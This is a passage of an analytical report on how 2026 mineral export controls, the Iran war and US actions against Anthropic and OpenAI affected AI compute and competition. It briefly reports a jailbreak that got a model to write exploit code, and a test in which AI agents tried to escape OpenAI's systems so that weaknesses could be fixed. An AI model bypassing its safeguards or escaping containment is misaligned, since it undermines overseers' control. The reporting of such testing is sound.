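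Beijing extended the truce briefly when it was about to expire. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October rules until 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States until 27 January. A separate ban on sales to the US military stayed in force throughout, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. On 1 December both suspensions and the April licences were still in effect, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

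### The modelled loss and the actual prices

USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), by the US Geological Survey, estimates what the United States would lose if China stopped exporting both metals to the whole world for a year. The model first works out how far prices would rise and how much metal would remain. It links the two through the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price goes up:

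quantity after / quantity before = (price after / price before)^ε

For gallium, the price elasticity of demand (ε) is −0.53. In the model, the price rises to about 2.6 times its old level, so the quantity available outside China falls by 39.5%. For germanium, ε is −0.245, the price rises by 26% and the quantity falls by only 5.5%. Canada, Belgium and Russia also produce germanium, and stocks alone could cover a cut of up to 58% in China's net exports.

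The model then uses a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another to calculate the pattern of production that stays closest to the old one without using more metal than is available. The resulting loss is $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. A gallium cut-off alone would cost $3.1 billion, or 0.013% of American GDP, and almost half of that would fall on the semiconductor industry. Higher prices would cause only 6% of the gallium loss, and the rest would come from goods that factories could not make.

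The estimate is a poor forecast of the effects of China's December 2024 ban, which applied only to the United States, so American buyers could still compete for metal elsewhere. On the other hand, the model covers a single year and uses data from 2021 and 2022, before AI data centres used so many optical parts.

Prices have risen far more than the model suggests. Kitco reports that by September 2026 gallium and germanium cost nine to ten times as much as in 2023. With the model's elasticities, a tenfold price would cut use outside China by 70% for gallium and 43% for germanium. Those figures are probably far too high, because the formula ignores other changes in demand. AI, fibre networks and thermal imaging have increased demand, and worried buyers have built up stocks. Some customers of the American company Edmund Optics now buy germanium before they have finished designing the product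 that needs it.

Chinese germanium exports have also fallen, by about 60% in 2025 according to the analyst quoted by TRT Haber.

Some metal may still reach the United States through third countries. Reliable figures for gallium and germanium are hard to find, but the small volumes would be easy to reroute. China's net exports of germanium in 2022 came to 35 tonnes, which two containers could carry. The metal can also arrive legally in finished parts, because a laser maker in Asia or Europe can buy the licensed material and sell its lasers to an American data centre.

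### Has AI hardware gone unmade?

The best-documented losses are in the car industry. Chinese exports of rare earth magnets were 74% lower in May 2025 than a year earlier, according to *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* (Keen and Georges, 2026). Ford had to stop producing the Explorer in Chicago because it ran out of magnets, according to HotNews' *Telefoane, mașini sau baterii. Cum poate strangula China economiile occidentale*, which cites the BBC. Magnet exports had recovered by December 2025, but some heavier rare earths remained in short supply.

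The most serious shortage for AI is of indium phosphide. Fast links between servers use lasers built on wafers of this material, and China has required export licences for it since February 2025. In May 2026 Coherent, an American maker of optical chips that Nvidia has invested in, warned of a shortage. Its chief executive then travelled to China with Trump, partly to complain about slow licences, according to Chen and Mo in *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*.

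The licence requirement disrupted sales at AXT, a Californian company that makes indium phosphide wafers in China. Its quarterly revenue from indium phosphide fell from $6.8 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $3.6 million in the second quarter of 2025. China granted the first permits in late June, and revenue rose to $13.1 million in the next quarter (Semiconductor Today, 2025). A year after the low point, it had reached a record $30.7 million (Semiconductor Today, 2026).

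North America's share of AXT's revenue fell from 11% before the controls to 1% afterwards. Yet the company says that several of the largest American data centre operators use its materials, presumably inside parts from suppliers elsewhere. So the licences delayed the wafers by some months and changed where they went, but the wafers still reached American data centres.

Rising demand also contributed to the shortage in 2026. AXT sold more than eight times as much indium phosphide as a year earlier, and demand was still growing. It is hard to say how much the licences added to the shortage. The Borecraft blog post *China's InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact* (2026) reports that the price of a six-inch wafer rose from about $1,400 to $5,000 and that China licensed only about 4,000 wafers in late May. These figures are hard to check, and AXT's record quarter suggests that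 more wafers than that left China.

None of these reports estimates how many fewer AI chips or servers were made because of a shortage of Chinese metals. AI chip production grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and packaging, memory and fab capacity are better-documented limits on it. A shortage of lasers would reduce the world's usable compute only if lasers became the bottleneck.

Even then, a short interruption would have a small effect on the lead. Suppose a shortage of optical parts had kept a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 chips out of service, and all the losses had fallen on American developers in proportion to their compute. By IFP's figures for installed stock and yearly supply, their compute at the end of the year would have been about 6% lower. With ninefold yearly growth in effective compute, that would set them back about ten days.

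Chinese laser makers do not need an export licence to buy wafers made in China, and AXT's sales to them more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. A long cut-off would therefore hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, unless Chinese laser makers sold the finished parts to both.

### The time and cost of new supply

Replacing Chinese gallium looks cheap compared with what companies spend on AI. According to UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*, the Pentagon is investing about $174 million in a gallium plant in Australia. That is little more than the price of one EUV lithography machine. In Greece, Metlen has started pilot production of gallium, and the Belgian company Umicore is recovering germanium from mining waste in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

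Replacing Chinese supply will take longer than one would expect from the price. An American industry association says manufacturers may need up to two years just to approve a new source of processed material. Much of the know-how is Chinese, and in December 2023 Beijing banned exports of technology for extracting gallium and tightened its restrictions on technology for processing rare earths. The American companies it listed in June 2026 included USA Rare Earth and MP Materials, which now runs Mountain Pass. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the listing largely symbolic for magnet exports but expects it to delay American rare earth projects and raise their costs.

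Substitutes can help in the meantime, though China also controls exports of some of them. One optics company told Reuters that it had halved its use of germanium in 18 months. Manufacturers are replacing gallium arsenide with indium phosphide in some chips, but indium phosphide also needs a Chinese export licence.

The largest risk for investors is that China will let prices fall again. According to USCC, China kept rare earth prices low after 2015. A refinery built for a shortage may not survive cheap competition, and non-Chinese yttrium oxide already costs 60% more than the average from all sources. From 1 January 2027, American law will bar the Pentagon from buying Chinese rare earth magnets, which will guarantee some demand for non-Chinese magnets. But RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article in favour of the ban, says defence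 companies have been lobbying to delay it.

### Bargaining over chip controls

The mineral controls have had more visible results in negotiations. In 2025 they helped make Washington back down in the trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). That July, China eased some of its rare earth restrictions, and the Trump administration told Nvidia it could resume sales of the H20 chip. The timing suggests an exchange, although Nvidia had also been lobbying hard for those sales.

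China gained a clearer concession on export controls with its October 2025 rules. *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), an article by the American law firm Clark Hill, reports that Washington delayed its Affiliates Rule in return for China pausing the rules. The Affiliates Rule would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign subsidiaries that are at least half owned by them. Without it, a blacklisted company may be able to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports that Washington also cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%.

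China gave up little in return, mainly rules it had announced three weeks earlier. But the Affiliates Rule was also only a few weeks old, so on export controls the truce mostly returned both countries to where they had been in the summer.

Trump did not agree to sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but he allowed sales of the older H200 less than six weeks after the Busan meeting. If the truce contributed to that decision, the mineral controls could have had a large effect on the lead in AI. There is no direct evidence of such a link, and Nvidia's lobbying and the 25% tariff on the chips are other possible reasons for the decision. Beijing's own import limits helped keep H200 deliveries small.

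In November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated what the two leaders had agreed and warned of countermeasures. The following week, it still extended the pause on its gallium and germanium ban. China's hold on these metals therefore did not prevent a major new chip control. But the extension is short, so Beijing can revive the ban in January if the United States enforces the rule strictly. Beijing may also have been encouraged by the return of Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of the chip controls, as head of Nvidia, which Trump had helped to secure on 23 November.

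IFP warned in 2025 that concessions on export controls would encourage China to escalate again to win more. China's controls on Japan and its listing of American rare earth companies lend this some support. The National also reports that American officials complain China has not fully delivered the minerals it promised. But by 1 December 2026 China had not revived the October rules, even though Washington had tightened its chip controls. Beijing may be holding back because it needs American tariff cuts, or because it expects threatening an embargo to be more useful than imposing one.

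### Whether use weakens the weapon

An embargo gives buyers a reason to stop depending on the country that imposed it. Thakare and Verma argue in *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification* that the 2025 controls had this effect, and the patents after 2010 are further evidence of it.

China still made 98.9% of the world's primary gallium and 68.6% of its germanium in 2025, two years after it began requiring export licences. Most of the new Western projects were announced only in 2026. Japan, which tried harder than any other country after 2010, reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths by about two percentage points a year. At that rate, China would keep most of its leverage through the years in which companies hope to automate AI research.

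Governments could move faster this time because they know the threat can return and now have military reasons to pay for supplies the market would not support. Refining gallium is also much easier to learn than making EUV machines. If both countries keep trying to replace what the other withholds, the United States will probably have its own gallium before China has its own advanced lithography.

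Until then, Beijing may gain more by repeatedly suspending a threatened ban than by imposing a permanent one. Each extension lowers the price that a new refinery can expect for its metal, while the short deadlines remind Washington that the supply could stop. A permanent ban would do more damage at first, but it would also guarantee high prices to anyone who built a plant outside China.

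## The 2026 Iran war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

China chose which metals to withhold and from whom, but nobody designed the largest supply shock of 2026 to affect AI. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, closed to hostile ships. The closure threatened AI by cutting supplies of helium to chip factories and natural gas to Asian power stations. Iran also attacked data centres in the Gulf states, whose oil money helps to fund AI companies.

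Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (10 April 2026) predicted that many more months of closure would probably not derail the growth of AI compute, because chipmakers earn so much from each chip that they could outbid other buyers for gas and helium. It rated the risk of disruption as low for Asian fabs and American data centres, medium for data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia, and high for investment from the Gulf. By December the closure had lasted nine months, long enough to check much of this forecast.

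### The strait from February to December

A ceasefire on 8 April did not restore normal shipping. In June a deal to reopen the strait seemed close, and Taiwan's state oil company, CPC, hoped to receive Qatari gas from early September, according to *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* (Liu, 2026). But fighting resumed in July. On 10 November Iran said it would not reopen the strait until the United States met its conditions.

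Some ships still get through, but estimates of the number vary widely. An average of 138 vessels a day crossed in 2025. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports about 32 crossings a day with American help between 22 and 25 November, less than a quarter of the 2025 average. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* cites a ship tracker that counted only 5.4 a day at the end of the month, 6% of normal. The tracker misses ships that switch off their transponders to avoid attack. UA.News' *More than 26 tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz daily* cites another firm's count of over 26 crossings a day by tankers alone in the first 19 days of November.

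Crossing the strait remains dangerous. Attackers struck 17 tankers in November, and about 218 ships were anchored east of the strait late in the month. The US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports.

### Helium and bromine

Fabs use helium to cool wafers, keep air out of their machines and find leaks. Helium comes mostly from natural gas fields, and Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply at one site, Ras Laffan. After Iranian attacks in March, Qatar shut all three helium plants there, according to China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026). CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that Qatar expects to need at least three years to return the whole site to full operation.

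Taiwan was the most exposed of the major helium buyers. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the island's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their rare gas imports, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. China imports about 85% of its helium and has bought more than half of those imports from Qatar, according to *China temporarily bans helium exports as US-Iran tensions flare again* (The Straits Times, 2026). The United States is the world's largest helium producer and could supply itself.

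Fabs could keep running if other users got less helium. The semiconductor industry uses 20–24% of the world's helium. If total supply falls by 30% and chipmakers buy as much as before, everyone else has to manage with almost 40% less. Some users did lose about that much. In CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*, a University of Chicago laboratory that needs helium for its magnets says its supplier offered half of what it had used the previous year. The price of helium outside long-term contracts tripled, and American exports rose by 70%, mostly to countries that make chips. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

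China protected its own factories by banning helium exports on 10 July. The ban probably removed little helium from the world market because China imports most of what it uses, though Chinese traders had been reselling some Russian helium abroad.

The big chipmakers seem to have had enough helium. TSMC said in April that it had several suppliers and a safety stock, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). SK Hynix saw "almost no chance" of being affected. In November a chemistry professor interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Smaller firms had less to spare. Polar Semiconductor, an American company that uses helium in almost half of its machines, had three suppliers, one of which was rationing it.

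It is unclear how long the shortage will last. A helium consultant quoted in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) thinks it would end almost immediately if the strait reopened. That seems too optimistic given the damage at Ras Laffan, although the market had a surplus in 2025 and may not need all of Qatar's output. Meanwhile, suppliers are drawing down helium stored in underground salt caverns. Asian fabs now depend heavily on American helium, most of which comes from a single facility in Wyoming.

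Fabs also use bromine, for etching. Two-thirds of the world's supply comes from Israel and Jordan, according to *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion*, a paper from an Indian think tank (Reddy and Reddy, 2026). Bromine's price surged early in the war. But neither country ships through Hormuz, so bromine supply depends more on whether the fighting reaches their factories and ports than on whether the strait is open.

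### Gas for Taiwanese and South Korean power stations

Before the war, about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas passed through Hormuz. By April, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30–40% of their electricity from gas, while mainland China gets only 3%. American gas prices stayed stable, according to Epoch AI, because the country's export terminals were already running at capacity. Higher prices abroad therefore could not increase American exports.

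Electricity is a small cost for a chipmaker. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price of about 11 US cents per kilowatt-hour, this electricity would have cost roughly $3 billion, or about 3% of its revenue. Epoch AI concluded that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. In a severe shortage, Taiwan and South Korea might ration power to businesses, but Epoch AI expected them to cut off other companies before the fabs.

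Later figures from Taiwan support this. Gas for its power stations cost over 70% more than before the war, according to UA.News' *Taipower forecasts fuel costs to rise by more than NT$160 billion*. Taipower, the state power company, expected the increase to add about $4.9 billion to its 2026 fuel bill. If TSMC paid a share of this in proportion to its 2024 electricity use, it would pay about $400 million, less than two days of its third-quarter profit.

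TSMC did not have to pay even that, because the government kept electricity prices unchanged through December. The government also asked lawmakers for money to cover part of Taipower's losses, so Taiwanese taxpayers are paying some of the cost of making the world's AI chips.

Taiwan also had to find other suppliers. In mid-September, bombing damaged the Saudi pipeline that carries oil to the Red Sea, and the sea's southern exit was under blockade. CPC bought replacement cargoes and said in October that it had secured oil and gas until the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Taiwán afirma que su suministro de gas y petróleo está "asegurado"* (2026).

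South Korea was similarly exposed. Reddy and Reddy report that 70% of its fossil fuel imports came through Hormuz and that its two big memory makers produce nearly 80% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. A power shortage there would have disrupted production of one of the scarcest parts of an AI chip. But Samsung forecast in October that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), so a long shutdown seems unlikely.

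### Chip output and prices

TSMC's sales rose in every quarter of the war.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue, in billions of US dollars | Net profit, in billions of Taiwan dollars |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35.9 | 572 |
| Second | 40.2 | 707 |
| Third | 46.7 | 763 |
| Fourth (company forecast) | 52.3–54.3 | Not forecast |

Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, because it also rises when TSMC raises prices or sells a larger share of expensive chips. But in October the company increased its growth forecast for the year from just over 40% to about 44% and said demand for AI chips was still far above supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). It also planned to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, up from the around $56 billion it had expected in April.

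TSMC warned in April that more expensive chemicals and gases might reduce its profit margin. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, nearly seven percentage points higher than a year earlier. This was slightly lower than in the second quarter, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* attributes the decline to the introduction of a new manufacturing process.

Chip buyers faced much higher prices, but mainly for reasons other than the war. According to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*, managers at the investment company BlackRock wrote in April that prices for some components had risen 17-fold in a year. They blamed demand from data centres and defence, and most of that year came before the war.

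Output might have grown even faster without the war, so these figures don't rule out that the war reduced it. But TSMC was already short of production capacity. As long as fabs had enough helium and power to run fully, a shortage elsewhere in the economy would not reduce the number of chips.

### Data centres in the Gulf

In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. Reddy and Reddy call these the first confirmed military strikes on commercial cloud data centres. The strikes interrupted Amazon's services, but Epoch AI notes that the sites were not AI data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI data centre under construction for OpenAI.

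The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan a combined 8–10 gigawatts of AI capacity (Soliman 2026, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*). If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, Stargate UAE would hold about 500,000 chips, or roughly a twelfth of the AI chips Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026.

Cancelling the project would be a large loss for the UAE, but while chips are scarce, another buyer would take those chips, probably in the United States. The world would lose some compute only if the new owner could not find a site with enough electricity.

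Soliman argues that the war will not stop the Gulf's plans, because the region still has cheap energy, patient investors and a location close to users in South Asia. However, Epoch AI cites a researcher who found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Soliman also says that air defences stopped about 95% of the missiles and drones that Iran launched up to early May. But the remaining 5% amounted to 403 hits, and a data centre is a large target that cannot move.

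By late May, the investment company Brookfield had confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. Most of the big American cloud companies had said little about their plans, and some were waiting. People in the industry told Soliman that work could speed up again once the outlook was clearer. He thought that would depend largely on a lasting agreement between the United States and Iran. The two countries still had not reached one in December.

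### Gulf money for AI companies

The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion and get new money mainly from oil and gas exports. In April, Saudi Arabia and the UAE could still export more than five million barrels of oil a day through pipelines, compared with the 20 million that used to pass through Hormuz. The September attack on the Saudi pipeline showed that this route was vulnerable too.

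A cut in Gulf investment would hurt some AI companies more than others. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for data centres from profits or by selling bonds, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside investors. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that $100 billion or more was available in the Middle East. Without that money, the gap between the big technology companies and the independent laboratories could widen, and compute would become more concentrated.

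Epoch AI thought the war's most important direct effect would be on Gulf investment in AI, but did not expect this effect to be decisive. It put that investment at tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide spending on AI could soon exceed $1 trillion. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* reported in the spring that three Gulf states were reviewing their investments, though Saudi Arabia and the UAE said their long-term plans had not changed. Gulf funds could also sell other assets to keep investing in AI.

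Transformer's greater concern was the wider economy. Expensive energy could push up inflation and interest rates, which would make it harder for AI companies to borrow. Technology shares were already falling. TSMC's shares recovered and by mid-October were up nearly 60% for the year. Its chief executive was still planning cautiously for 2027, because high component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting sales of consumer electronics.

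### Who fell behind

There is no sign that the war changed the American lead over China. Both countries kept getting chips, and Huawei's output depended much more on high-bandwidth memory than on helium. The United States had its own gas and helium, but it relied on Taiwan for most of its AI chips, so it was more exposed than its stable gas prices suggested. A power cut at Taiwan's fabs would have hurt American developers more than Chinese ones.

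The war probably set the Gulf states back the most. They had hoped to become a major centre for AI, and the war gave companies a reason to build elsewhere. Reddy and Reddy suggest India as an alternative.

Europe may have lost some planned data centres, but existing ones had little reason to close. In Epoch AI's example, based on American electricity prices, an Nvidia H100 each year uses about $1,000 of electricity and rents for over $15,000. A 70% rise in electricity prices would add $700, less than 5% of the rent. European electricity usually costs more, so the increase there would be larger. Epoch AI thinks a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some new projects, particularly those of smaller cloud companies with weak finances. Europe already had far less AI compute than the United States, and such cancellations would widen the gap.

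Taiwan and South Korea paid more for energy, but their chipmakers did not fall behind. The more lasting change may be their greater dependence on the United States. The American share of Taiwan's LNG imports should rise from 10% in 2025 to more than 20% in 2026, according to UA.News' *US share of Taiwan’s LNG imports to exceed 20% in 2026* (2026). Taiwan is also considering an investment of up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan gas project that could begin deliveries in 2032. Alaskan gas would avoid the Persian Gulf but would still have to reach Taiwan by sea.

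## Shocks to a single laboratory and to allied countries in 2026

The Iran war left Taiwan more dependent on American gas. In June 2026, many American allies found that they also depended on the US government for access to the best AI models. The government told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for customers everywhere. OpenAI then paused some of its AI development twice, in the summer and in September. These shocks affected individual American laboratories and allied countries, so they could change which of them was ahead even if the American lead over China stayed the same.

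### The licence order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government.

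On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Bloomberg (2026), which saw his letter, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

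Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

| Period in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
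|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Selected partners |
| 12–26 June | None | None |
| 26 June–1 July | None | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | General public | Selected partners |

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which applied only to Mythos 5. Anthropic said the organisations were American and that they operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). It had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic disabled it.

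The order's terms favoured Americans over foreigners from the start, but it had that effect only from 26 June, when some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 and foreign ones did not. For the first two weeks, it affected Anthropic's American and foreign customers alike, and the shock was one-sided only in its effect on Anthropic relative to other laboratories.

### The dispute over the order

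Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had revealed nothing new. It found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak would have given China little it didn't already have, even if Fable 5 had not been withheld. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the order lifted, but about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift it.

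The White House blamed Anthropic for not cooperating. A senior official said export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. That dispute may have made a compromise harder, but it does not show that the security concern was a pretext.

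The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, raises three problems:

- The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that giving customers remote access to software was not an export.
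- One of the rules that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but his order applied to foreigners from every country.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order without settling whether it had the power to issue it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which had extended export controls to model weights (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). But Lutnick had relied on other powers, so a later secretary could try to send another laboratory a similar letter.

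### What the allies lost

Anthropic had earlier let 200 institutions in 15 countries use another powerful model, Mythos Preview, to look for security weaknesses, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). So foreign governments had reason to see access as a security matter. The order cut off even the EU's cybersecurity agency, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that European officials raised the issue with the White House.

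The European Commission objected that such measures must not discriminate against partners (Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). In France, rival politicians such as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella joined calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning AI controlled by France or Europe (AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026)).

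The immediate loss was small. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it, and allies could still use older American models. A ban on all the leading American models would hurt allies much more, because they would have to use open-weight models, which are several months behind.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence and that allies can lose access to them within days. It adds that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

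In their view, most countries can realistically run AI models on computers they control but cannot keep training frontier models. The cost of training one grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a country that could just afford a frontier model this year could pay for only 29–50% of one next year on the same budget. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

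Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources regionally and keep open-weight models as a backup. Guarantees help only if the government that gives them honors them. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which makes them politically awkward for American allies, and running them at scale still requires mostly American chips. Allies looking for a substitute for Fable 5 had no European model of similar quality, whereas European manufacturers already had competitive products when American export rules discouraged satellite buyers after 1999.

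### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused parts of its AI development for two weeks because its models had become capable of serious cyberattacks and it needed better ways to contain them. It announced the pause on 18 August, and Fortune (2026) describes it as the company's first for safety reasons. OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI thought its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level, and confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra to customers two days later.

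The second pause began around 20 September and stopped both the internal use of OpenAI's frontier models and their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Both resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI restricted internet access and had AI agents try to escape from its systems so that it could fix the weaknesses they found.

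Some of the evidence that the systems are now safer comes from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found other vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in October they said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all progress at OpenAI, it would have lost that much time relative to a rival that kept working. The actual loss was probably smaller, since the first pause covered only part of its work and researchers could still plan experiments. Twenty-five days is about an eighth of the average Chinese lag of seven months. But it is longer than the two-week lead over Google DeepMind that OpenAI's estimated compute would have given it at the end of 2025, so even a partial pause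 could change the ranking of American laboratories.

Anthropic's June suspension mainly affected its sales. The company could keep training models, although for two weeks its foreign employees could not use its newest ones without a licence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion by May. At that rate, all its models would earn about $2.3 billion in 19 days. Fable 5 was new and the older models stayed on sale, so the suspension must have cost Anthropic much less.

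OpenAI could not take full advantage of Anthropic's absence. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's exemptions, it released one of its new models but, at the government's request, only to partners whose names it had shared with officials (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

### Standing before and after

The shocks were too short to show up clearly in general measures of capability. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, which is 0.7 points in 18 days and one point in 25 days. The uncertainty about a single model's score can be far larger. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 was 11 points wide.

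Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes another combined index but sometimes changes the tests in it, so a laboratory's score can rise or fall between versions even if its model stays the same. New releases also make scores harder to compare over time. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and then Astra. Comparing scores from before and after the shocks would mostly measure differences between these models, which the laboratories were already developing when the shocks occurred.

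Prices and products suggest that both companies stayed competitive. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by usage, because it feared running short of compute. In July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes this mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than three weeks after the suspension ended, Anthropic was more worried about having enough compute to serve its customers than about attracting them.

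OpenAI's August pause did not keep it from the frontier either. OpenAI priced Astra the same as Fable 5, and Willison (2026) noted that Astra appeared to score higher than Fable 5 on most of the tests OpenAI reported, though the figures were OpenAI's own. The pause may have delayed Astra, but neither company clearly lost its place among the leaders.

### Who gains when one laboratory stumbles

None of these shocks took chips away from a laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips largely from five American companies. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. While Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic could use its rented chips for other models or for research, and the owners could still charge rent.

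A suspension lasting many months might force a laboratory to give up chips. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly doubled to about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and it would struggle to sustain that if it could not sell its best models. The chips' owners would easily find other customers, because rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% in 2026. Google could also move chips to its own laboratory from its cloud business, which gets about half of its AI compute.

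Compute can move quickly from one laboratory to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of what xAI was probably using at the end of 2025. If OpenAI took over chips that Anthropic had given up, compute would become more concentrated among laboratories without changing the five owners' share.

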